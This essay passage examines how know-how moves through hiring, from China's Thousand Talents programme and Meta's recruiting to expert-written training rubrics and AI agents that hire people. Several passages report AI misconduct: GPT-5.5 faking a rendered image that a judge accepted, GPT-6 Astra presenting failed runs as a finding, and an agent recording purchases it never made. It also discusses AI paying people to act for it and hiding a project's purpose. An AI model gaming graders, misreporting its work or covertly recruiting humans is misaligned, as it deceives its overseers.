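*Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts 16,190 applications to the young programme between 2011 and 2017. Officials offered places to 3,589 people, and 3,083 accepted. The average recruit was about 35 and had finished a doctorate five and a half years earlier. The whole Thousand Talents Plan had recruited 7,000 to 8,000 people by 2018, but many local governments ran their own programmes. Khang (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, put the total recruited by national and local programmes between 2008 and 2016 at 60,000 or more. The ministry responsible stopped publishing totals around 2017.

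### Successors, and the position in 2026

China stopped promoting the plan in 2018, while American investigators were looking into its recruits. In 2019 it merged the plan's branches into a programme for "high-end foreign experts" and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants. A Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2023) found that the government had quietly revived the original idea, with typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war* identifies the main replacement as Qiming, a programme under the industry ministry. Without published names, outside researchers cannot evaluate the successor programmes as they did the young programme.

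By 2026 China had added a new visa for scientists. The city of Beijing has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, according to *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such programmes.

Prominent scientists are moving to China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate. A New York Post count, reprinted as *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), covers moves since 2024. These lists include only the best-known people. Among scientists who publish in the most selective journals, the Stanford brief reports 1,409 returnees in 2022 alone.

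China has had less success with people who have no ties to the country, and with AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, even though the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners.

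### Who accepted, and how they did

Shi, Liu and Wang evaluated the first four rounds of the young programme in the journal *Science* in 2023. They first compared people who accepted a place with people who turned one down. The figures below come from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* and Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*:

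| Before the move | Accepted (339 people) | Declined (73 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Rank among young scientists in the US with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The recruits were good, but the best candidates tended to stay abroad. Wang said in Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (2023) that the offer appealed most to people who could run their own research but had no funding for it there.

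The scientists who declined were stronger than the recruits to begin with, which made them a poor baseline. Shi and colleagues therefore matched each recruit with similar scientists who stayed abroad. According to Yirka (2023), in *China's Young Thousand Talents program found to be largely successful*, the matched scientists had also gone to college in China and had earned doctorates at the same institutions, in the same fields and at about the same time. Shi and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how the recruits' output changed relative to that of the matched scientists.

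The recruits published 27 percent more papers than their counterparts abroad. They had slightly fewer papers as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, but 144 percent more as last author, who in most sciences is the head of the laboratory. So the programme's clearest effect was to let researchers who had worked in someone else's laboratory run their own.

When Shi and colleagues controlled for funding and team size, the recruits' last-authored output fell from 2.4 times that of their counterparts to 1.4 times, which removes about 70 percent of the advantage. They barely led in total papers. The higher output therefore mostly reflects the money and students China gave the recruits rather than know-how they brought with them. Consistent with this, the gains were largest in fields that need expensive equipment, such as chemistry and engineering, and did not appear in mathematics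 or theoretical physics. This doesn't mean the programme failed, since those resources were what it offered. The recruits gained resources by moving, whereas the analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank lost support staff.

Ash and colleagues got a less favourable result. They matched recruits from 2011 to 2013 with other eligible researchers who had Chinese surnames and experience abroad. The recruits' output fell for about three years after they joined, then rose to 13.5 percent above the comparison group's in years four to six. Over the whole period, the early drop and the later gain roughly cancelled out.

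Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Shi and colleagues shifted the publication data by two years because papers usually appear well after the research is done. This adjustment is sensible, but it counts papers from a recruit's first two years in China as work done abroad, so some of the dip that Ash and colleagues found would drop out of the comparison.

### Whether anyone else learned

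Even a large rise in recruits' output would not show that China had learned much, because anyone can read a published paper. If a chemist writes a paper in Shanghai instead of Boston, China's publication count rises by one, but the world knows only what it would have known anyway. Know-how spreads only if the chemist's students and colleagues get better at their own work.

Ash and colleagues studied 751 university departments that received recruits, comparing the scientists already there with scientists in other departments of the same university and in the same field elsewhere. After the first recruit arrived, the existing scientists each published about 0.1 more papers a year, a rise of 2 to 3 percent. Citations to their work did not change, and the share of their papers in the top tenth of journals fell slightly.

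The estimated gain of a tenth of a paper per colleague implies about 19 extra papers a year in the median department, which had 188 researchers, but this total counts a paper with five local authors five times. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors reduces the gain to 0.02 papers per colleague, or about four a year for the whole department.

The best evidence that know-how was involved is that colleagues' gains depended on where the recruits had trained. Practically all of the gain came from recruits with foreign doctorates. The roughly 39 percent who had earned their doctorates in China and gone abroad only afterwards had almost no effect on colleagues. If colleagues had benefited only from the money or prestige that came with a recruit, where the recruit had studied should not have mattered. Recruits also began writing more papers with people who had only just started publishing,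 presumably their own doctoral students.

The estimate is fragile, though. In December 2021, a summary by the same team (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021) reported that colleagues produced about 2 percent less after a recruit arrived, while the recruits got a large boost. Seven months later both findings had changed, and the effect on colleagues had gone from minus 2 percent to plus 2 percent. An effect that changes sign between drafts is probably small. By 2024, the team thought that much of what they saw was good departments growing by drawing scientists from elsewhere in the Chinese system, and that the programme had not changed the country's overall trend (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2024).

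Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026), summarised in the Stanford brief on returning scientists, found much larger benefits. They studied all returnees who published in elite journals, whether or not a programme had funded them. When Chinese scientists who already had foreign co-authors published their first paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose 8 percent that year and was up about 15 percent three years later. Among local scientists who had worked with neither returnees nor foreigners, one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent gain.

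There is reason to doubt that last figure, because it would be surprising if working near a returnee helped more than writing papers with one. Scientists with no foreign contacts may have had more to learn, but universities that attract returnees are also likely to be improving for other reasons, such as new buildings and bigger budgets. Ru and colleagues adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but that would not account for all of these improvements. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences.

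China's rise in science has other possible causes. Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, in *The rise of China in academic research*, link the surge in Chinese publications to a national science plan of 2006, two years before Thousand Talents began. Scientists can also help their home country without returning. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, found that papers by Chinese researchers abroad and papers from China were especially likely to cite each other, and they credit the researchers abroad with part of China's catch-up. In the terms used for Slater and Khan, T0 for Chinese science would have been fairly short even if nobody had returned.

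All of this concerns universities. There is less evidence on companies, but the results of an older scheme suggest that businesses are hard to move. The Chunhui Cup, a competition for Chinese entrepreneurs abroad, shortlisted 2,528 projects between 2006 and 2018, and only 448 of them relocated to China.

### The American security case

American officials worried most about the part-time recruits. A recruit who moves to China permanently takes what they know when they leave, but one who spends ten months a year in an American laboratory and two in a Chinese one can keep bringing over new results, and may even build a copy of the American laboratory. Part-time recruits also keep their old colleagues and equipment, so they avoid most of the usual losses from changing employers. Dean Boyd, a spokesperson for American counterintelligence, told Reuters that acquiring top talent is "often just as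 good as acquiring the technology itself" (Conservative Daily News, 2023). The evidence from CXMT and Libya suggests that this claim is too strong.

In 2019 the US Department of Energy barred its staff and contractors from talent recruitment programmes run by countries it considered sensitive. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred federally funded researchers from Chinese and Russian programmes. The US Department of Defense's *FY23 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (2024) names Thousand Talents as a threat to national security.

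Joining the plan was not in itself a crime, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but hiding it was. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, the former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying to the federal government about his ties to the plan. He was not convicted of stealing technology. He now works full-time in China, running a research institute in Shenzhen.

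Lieber's prosecution was part of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department had launched in 2018 to fight economic espionage. Several other cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month after critics accused it of racial profiling.

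The China Initiative may also have helped Chinese recruiters. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) used publication records to track Chinese-born scientists and found that returns to China had been rising steadily and accelerated after 2018, except in the life sciences. When the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu announced he was leaving the University of California, Los Angeles, a popular article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back. The pandemic overlapped with this period, so the initiative probably does not explain the whole increase.

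### Hiring for ability and hiring for a process

Prosecutors say CXMT paid some recruits $1 million or more each because they knew how Samsung made a particular chip. Young Thousand Talents paid instead for the ability to do research, which is lawful to take anywhere and useful in many fields. Its recruits were young academics, not factory engineers, so few could have brought a process recipe. Each got about $75,000 personally and up to six times as much for research, usually on a subject of their own choosing.

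The results of Thousand Talents are much harder to measure than those of CXMT's recruitment, because nobody set the programme a target as clear as making working memory chips. With CXMT, one can at least argue about how many years the Korean recruits saved. The programme's benefits may also take longer to appear than the studies could follow. Its first young recruits reached China only in 2011, and the effect of Jewish chemists who fled to the United States on American patents peaked about two decades after they arrived.

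The successor programmes have moved closer to CXMT's approach. The 2019 programme gives priority to "stranglehold" technologies, which foreign governments can cut off, and Reuters found that the revived recruitment drive targeted chip experts in particular. Lin Nan, the former head of light sources at ASML, falls between the two approaches. He joined a research institute and could presumably have worked on many things, but China had an obvious use for what he already knew.

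## How AI companies acquire know-how by hiring people

AI companies acquire know-how by hiring in two ways. They recruit each other's researchers to learn how rivals build their models, much as Texas Instruments recruited Teal. They also pay doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and scientists to write material that a model can use to learn their work. These experts may each work for only a few hours, and their know-how has to end up in software.

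### Meta's recruits from rival laboratories

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was falling behind other AI developers. Senior staff had left and its Llama 4 model had been poorly received, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted for it.

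Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the group. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from companies including Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI. Ten came from OpenAI. Four of those signed at about the same time, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team, according to Fortune (2025). Meta also hired Jack Rae from Google, where he was a technical lead for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

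OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years, though none of the ten OpenAI recruits received an offer that large. Part of the money replaced shares that recruits gave up by leaving, so Meta paid less for know-how than the full value of the packages.

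*What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) reports that only one person, Ethan Knight, had left the core research group by late August 2025. Two others who had reportedly left had never started. But a count taken after two months is little evidence of how long recruits stay. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, left in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant.

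### How much credit the recruits deserve

The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the four OpenAI researchers signed. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, so the recruits did not shorten the time between major models. If they saved Meta time, they did it by making the new model better than it would have been without them.

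Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes Muse Spark as a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI released such a model in 2024, so its former staff had useful experience. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025, and Meta could have learned part of what it needed from that paper.

By October 2026, Meta had not overtaken the companies it had recruited from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Meta may still have closed much of the gap. Its rivals kept improving, and what a recruit knew about OpenAI's methods in June 2025 was over a year old by then.

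Nobody can separate the recruits' contribution from that of money and computing power. If Meta had paid each of the 16 recruits $300 million, which it did not, the total would have been $4.8 billion, about a third of its investment in Scale AI. It was also building enormous data centres. Meta already had a lot of computing power when Llama 4 disappointed, which suggests that it lacked something else. That could have been know-how, but Meta changed its leadership, organisation and researchers within a few months, and any of these changes could have helped.

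### From an expert's judgement to a training signal

Experts who write training material are mostly hourly contractors. Rutgers describes a few large firms that hire them and sell the data they produce to AI laboratories. The headline of InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* gives a rate of $150 an hour.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which implies that the whole company was worth about $29 billion. This is only a rough sign of how much expert data is worth, because Meta was also paying to get Wang. The market for expert data has become quite specialised. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe using 14 data firms to make the 206 tasks in a single test, which covers fields from chip design to law.

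A typical task becomes a training signal in five steps:

1. An expert, say a banker, writes a realistic request and supplies any files it needs.
2. The banker writes a rubric, a marking scheme made up of yes-or-no criteria.
3. The model attempts the task several times.
4. A second model checks each attempt against the criteria, and the share it meets becomes its score.
5. The training software makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

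In simplified form:

training signal for an attempt = its score − average score of all attempts at that task

Suppose the rubric has eight criteria and four attempts meet seven, five, five and three of them. The average is five, so the first attempt gets a signal of +2/8, the last gets −2/8, and the middle two get zero. If all four had met the same number, the model would have learned nothing from the task. So experts have to write tasks that the model does well on some attempts and badly on others.

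Some tasks can be graded without a rubric. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) uses hidden software tests to grade programming tasks and checks answers to chart questions against an expert's answer, which is often a range of acceptable values.

Models can also learn by imitation. *Agent-R²* (2026) first trained a small model on 3,000 worked examples, which taught it to inspect files and use tools as an expert would. The paper then used rubrics on 1,000 other tasks to teach the model to recover from mistakes and meet more of a task's requirements.

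### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric contains only what its writer thought to include. A doctor writing one might require answers to mention kidney function but forget to specify the level at which a drug becomes dangerous. A model can then earn the mark with a vague remark that would not help a patient.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested a method for repairing medical rubrics. When an answer earned marks but withheld something important, the method added a criterion naming the missing fact. On difficult tasks, training with the original kind of rubric raised a small model's score by 10 points, compared with 28 for repaired rubrics. On typical tasks, the repair added only 2.8 points. So much of what the first rubrics lacked could be written down once somebody saw where they failed.

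Other knowledge is harder to put into words. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses software, rather than interviews with experts, to find criteria that distinguish experts' writing from a model's. It then trains the model to meet those criteria and repeats the process. The model's writing improved greatly in three fields, but the learned criteria "do not yet fully capture expert quality". The method also depends on finished work, which leaves out dead ends.

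An employer could try to capture the dead ends by recording people as they work. In April 2026 Meta installed software that recorded its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data. Such records include steps an expert would not think to mention, though not always the reasons for them. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, report that over 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme and that Meta had scaled it back by June. They point out that a worker can do the job well and still obstruct the training, for instance by not explaining how they diagnosed a problem. In their theoretical model, this obstruction delays the training, and a bonus for completing it removes the delay.

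An experiment by Cullen, Li and Li suggests that people do hold back. They showed half of 971 online participants a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 percent of those shown the video refused to sell their past survey answers for $10, compared with 25 percent of the others. Survey answers are not trade secrets, so the result is only weak evidence of what a surgeon or banker would do.

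A contractor also has less bargaining power than a recruit. Singh and Agrawal found that firms could depend on a recruited inventor for at least eight years. Once a contractor has delivered a rubric, they have nothing more to withhold, and the laboratory can reuse the rubric without paying again.

### Whether expert-written data improves a model

Published measurements show modest gains. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on tasks from a set of 402 requests, averaging 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. The model's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, or about two more criteria met for every five answers, then declined as training continued. These scores were on the training tasks, so they could partly reflect memorisation. On a separate test of following instructions, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine kinds of instruction, and its largest gain was 4.5 percentage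 points. The experiment was tiny (grading cost about $12), and large laboratories presumably get more from far more data.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues for expert rubrics by showing how much models still miss. The best model it tested passed 40.4 percent of 75 tasks. Such scores make the individual answers look worse than they are, because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. A model that meets each of ten criteria 90 percent of the time will meet all ten only 35 percent of the time.

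Experts may not have to write the rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI models wrote them, and a small model trained on only 1,000 to 3,000 tasks outscored models trained by several other methods. But the models that wrote the rubrics had probably learned from experts' data, so the result may show that expertise is easy to copy once one model has it, rather than that nobody needed the experts.

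### How far models can do experts' work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or drawing a floor plan, and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

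Expert-written data may well have contributed to this rise, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much. The models also had more computing power and better general training. In the test that included Fable 5, the evaluators gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Any of these changes could raise a score without new rubrics. To isolate the experts' contribution, a laboratory would have to train two copies of the same model in the same way, giving only one of them the experts' material.

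The same evaluators built an automated judge that agreed with humans about older models but accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its crude 3D model. If a laboratory used such a judge to compute rewards during training, its model could learn to make convincing fakes.

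*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work at Epoch AI. Models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those needing judgement. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding. Samuel Slater had a comparable failure when cotton piled up on his carding machine, but he recognised that the machine was at fault. Examples did not always help the models, as Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after seeing many of Epoch's.

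Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard on any task either, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. Different training material could explain the gap, but so could many other differences between the models.

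Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent on freelance projects is compatible with its failure at Epoch. Freelance clients usually write down what they want, while employees are expected to know what their organisation considers good work. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argued that human recruits need time inside a firm to learn what matters there.

Models score higher on some tests that data suppliers build. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a top score of 75.5 percent on long tasks in banking, law and consulting. Mercor supplies experts to AI laboratories, so models may have been trained on similar tasks. It also has an interest in showing that such training works.

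### Hands-on skill

The client receives all of this work as files. People who grow crystals or adjust carding machines also have to handle materials and notice when something looks wrong, and they write down few of those observations.

Recent results show that AI models can design things that work in the physical world. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins GPT-6.2 helped design, about 11 percent, attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and its sister model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests.

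A working design is good evidence of engineering knowledge, but it does not show that the model could have made the object. A laboratory had to produce the 322 proteins and measure whether they attached. The robotics results come closer to showing manual skill, but a robot that handles objects well in a test may still lack the experience to tell why a particular batch failed.

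## Whether an AI could close its gaps by hiring human experts

An AI that cannot tell why a batch failed could hire someone who can, much as Moses Brown hired Samuel Slater when his spinning machines did not work. If hiring experts were a quick and reliable way to get every kind of know-how, a lack of hands-on experience would hardly slow an AI down.

### The argument and the cases

The argument that hiring would work has five premises:

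1. The missing know-how belongs to people who would take the job.
2. These people can teach the AI, or do the skilled work on its behalf.
3. The AI can absorb what they teach.
4. The AI can get the equipment, materials and other staff that the work requires.
5. All of this happens fast.

Several works on advanced AI rely on parts of the idea that an AI could close its gaps by hiring human experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that a very capable AI could earn money and use it to buy services and hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that an AI without a body could pay or persuade people to act for it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect AI to direct human workers first and robots later. All three works concern AI more capable than today's.

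An AI could expect to find good experts to hire, though not always the best ones or all the ones it needed. Experts often change employers for a good enough offer, as Slater, Teal, Liang Mong-song and ASML's veterans did. But Libya reportedly failed to recruit two scientists from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, and the strongest candidates for the Young Thousand Talents program tended to stay abroad. Hiring any one person may also not be enough, since nobody at Los Alamos held all of the laboratory's know-how.

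Many experts can teach others once they are hired. Soviet engineers trained the workforces of whole steelworks, and Daewoo's trainees learned enough in eight months to help found an industry. Recruits who teach nobody can still do the work themselves, as the inventors in Singh and Agrawal's study often did. Some recruits are less useful outside the system they know. Joseph Hague, for example, could build a spinning jenny but could not assemble a mule.

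Texas Instruments could absorb Teal's knowledge because it already made transistors, and Soviet engineers could learn from the V-2 because they already built rockets. Libya and the Beverly cotton mill lacked that background. An AI would start with far more relevant knowledge than either of them.

The cases most strongly contradict the assumption that everything besides know-how is available. Teal needed DuPont's silicon, von Braun's team built little for almost five years without a large budget, HSMC ran out of money, Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers, and SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. An AI would face the same export controls and delivery times as any other customer.

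The cases are much stronger evidence for quick first copies than for quick competitive production. Slater needed 11 months to make his first yarn and Teal's group needed less than 16 to make its first silicon transistor, but CXMT took three to seven years to mass-produce memory.

### Two arguments for slower progress

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even AI systems that fully automated AI research would not soon become expert at everything else. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The essay quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of the extreme opposing view, in which technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in "months or weeks or days". Reed's case against this runs roughly as follows:

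- Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
- For most tasks, the text that models learn from contains descriptions and advice, but no record of anyone doing the task.
- A model that learns from fewer examples is no better off if there are no examples.
- Simulations cannot fill the gap, because developers cannot check them without real results. Some information, such as what customers will buy, does not exist until someone makes them an offer.

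The best reason to think an AI could close its gaps by hiring experts is that they have already had the practice the AI lacks. There may be no public record of how people close investment deals, but someone who has closed forty of them might take a consulting job.

Reed's argument suggests that hiring experts is more a way for an AI to get practice than a substitute for practice. Interviewing an expert gives the AI more description and advice, but Reed notes that Claude writes compellingly about the board game Dominion without being great at it. An AI would learn more by working with the expert on a real project, where it can see what the expert does and what happens next, but it would learn only as fast as the project moves. Reed allows that AI companies could re-create parts of the economy themselves, though this would take time and money. Hiring experts looks like one way to do that.

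An AI might also learn on the job as people do, and so need very little practice beforehand. Reed doubts that developers could perfect this ability without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is the weaker part of the essay, because a developer that hired experts in many fields could ask them for such problems.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) is the text of a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, like electricity, which took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. Narayanan counts the tacit knowledge of professions such as medicine and law among the barriers to using AI, along with unreliable models, regulation and the work of fitting AI into existing systems. He expects people to overcome these barriers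 over decades.

That forecast concerns whole economies, and a single organisation can move much faster. Texas Instruments did not have to wait for the rest of American industry to learn about silicon. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the start, because it would have no old factory to rearrange.

But Narayanan also describes bottlenecks that would slow even a single determined project. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. An AI that hired every expert on a disease might choose better drugs to test, but it would still have to wait for the results.

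### How an AI differs from earlier recipients

An AI has read most of what people have written about a subject, so experts would not have to teach it the basics. It can question many experts at once and store every answer, so it depends less on any one person staying. It can also direct skilled people without learning their skills, much as Slater relied on Pawtucket's woodworkers and metalworkers.

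However, Slater was present when the cotton piled up on the carding machine, while an AI without a body has to rely on cameras, sensors and whatever its staff think worth reporting. It also has no premises and no reputation of its own like the one that helped Teal attract young scientists to Dallas.

Judging advice may be even harder. On subjects nobody has written about, false experts could mislead an AI as easily as they misled George Cabot's mill at Beverly. The AI could ask ten engineers the same question and compare their answers, which Cabot could not easily do. This would catch individual bluffers, but not a mistake that all ten had learned at the same factory.

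An AI also has to know when to ask. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model a manager who decides which questions to send to scarce experts. Let d be the distance between a question and what people already know. Then

value of an answer from existing knowledge = 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

value of an expert's answer = 1 − ηd²

Here q is the distance at which existing knowledge stops being useful, and η (eta) measures how quickly questions get harder for the expert. With q = 0.25 and η = 2, for illustration:

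| Distance (d) | Existing knowledge | Expert | Gain from asking the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the paper's model, the manager should use the experts mainly on questions just beyond existing knowledge. Some of those experts are AIs, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that learns what it can from reading and hires people for the rest. However, the manager in the model knows how far each question is from existing knowledge and what each worker can do, and an AI may not. If it overestimated what it had learned from reading, it would answer questions itself that it should have taken to an expert.

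Narayanan's research group found that AI models had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes consistency and a model's ability to detect its own errors. A model with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Hired experts could work around predictable failures by checking only the tasks where they occur, but they would have to check everything if the failures were unpredictable.

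### Who does the hiring

The simplest arrangement is for a company to hire experts openly and let an AI interview them and plan the work. The company can sign contracts, rent a building and take responsibility for what happens, and applicants can look up the company. AI developers already do something similar when they pay experts to write training data.

No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out. So far, a human or a company has had to stand behind any agent that hires people itself. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", even if the AI did what its owners wanted. If legislators agree, they could restrict hiring by agents without affecting companies that merely use AI.

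An employer might also hide what the work is for. CXMT and China's EUV project reportedly hid some of their recruitment from outsiders, but those recruits presumably knew what they were building. Hiding the purpose from the experts themselves would make them less useful, because they give better advice when they understand the whole project. The research on inventors' teams also suggests that one member's part of a task is worth little without the others. Specialists are also the most likely to notice that a request does not fit its stated purpose. Concealment would probably work better for simple errands than for tasks that require difficult know-how, but there is little evidence either way.

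### Marketplaces where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks such as deliveries and photographs, opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the site on 20 February, when it advertised 539,000 registered workers. Requesters had offered 12,049 openings since the launch, or one for every 45 workers. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), an Ars Technica reporter describes earning nothing. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

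Most of the employers also seem to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 task listings from one day in May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Only 72, or 9 percent, had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 display names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings. Two rival markets were nearly empty. The labels are not very reliable because users or the platform supply them. The listings also don't show whether anyone did the work.

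Almost half of the listings required physical action, and many required proof of it, such as a photograph. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those with a human label. An employer that cannot visit the site has an obvious reason to want such proof, but YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis.

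A photograph can show that a worker delivered a parcel but is much less useful for checking a process engineer's advice, so even a busy market of this kind would reveal little about acquiring know-how. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up funder, mentions more ambitious projects, including data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no results.

### A shop and a café

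Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has let AI agents manage permanent staff. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop on a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* lists orders and changes to staff schedules that no human approved in advance.

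A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. It analysed the lease, arranged electricity and permits, and advertised for staff within days. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona hired two baristas and turned down applicants with too little speciality coffee experience. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. AI agents can therefore already recruit people for ordinary jobs, though they make mistakes. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

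The agents have been worse at running things afterwards. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days ordered bread too late for the café to sell sandwiches. In Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), an Andon employee blames the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Once an old order falls outside that limit, Mona no longer takes it into account.

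One worker at the store run by Luna, an AI store manager, was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs had to ask Luna to search its records for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

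These failures weaken the claim that an AI keeps every answer. The policy was in storage, but Luna did not look it up when it mattered. An AI with 5,000 hours of expert interviews on file could easily make the same mistake. Questioning many people at once also causes trouble. When about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

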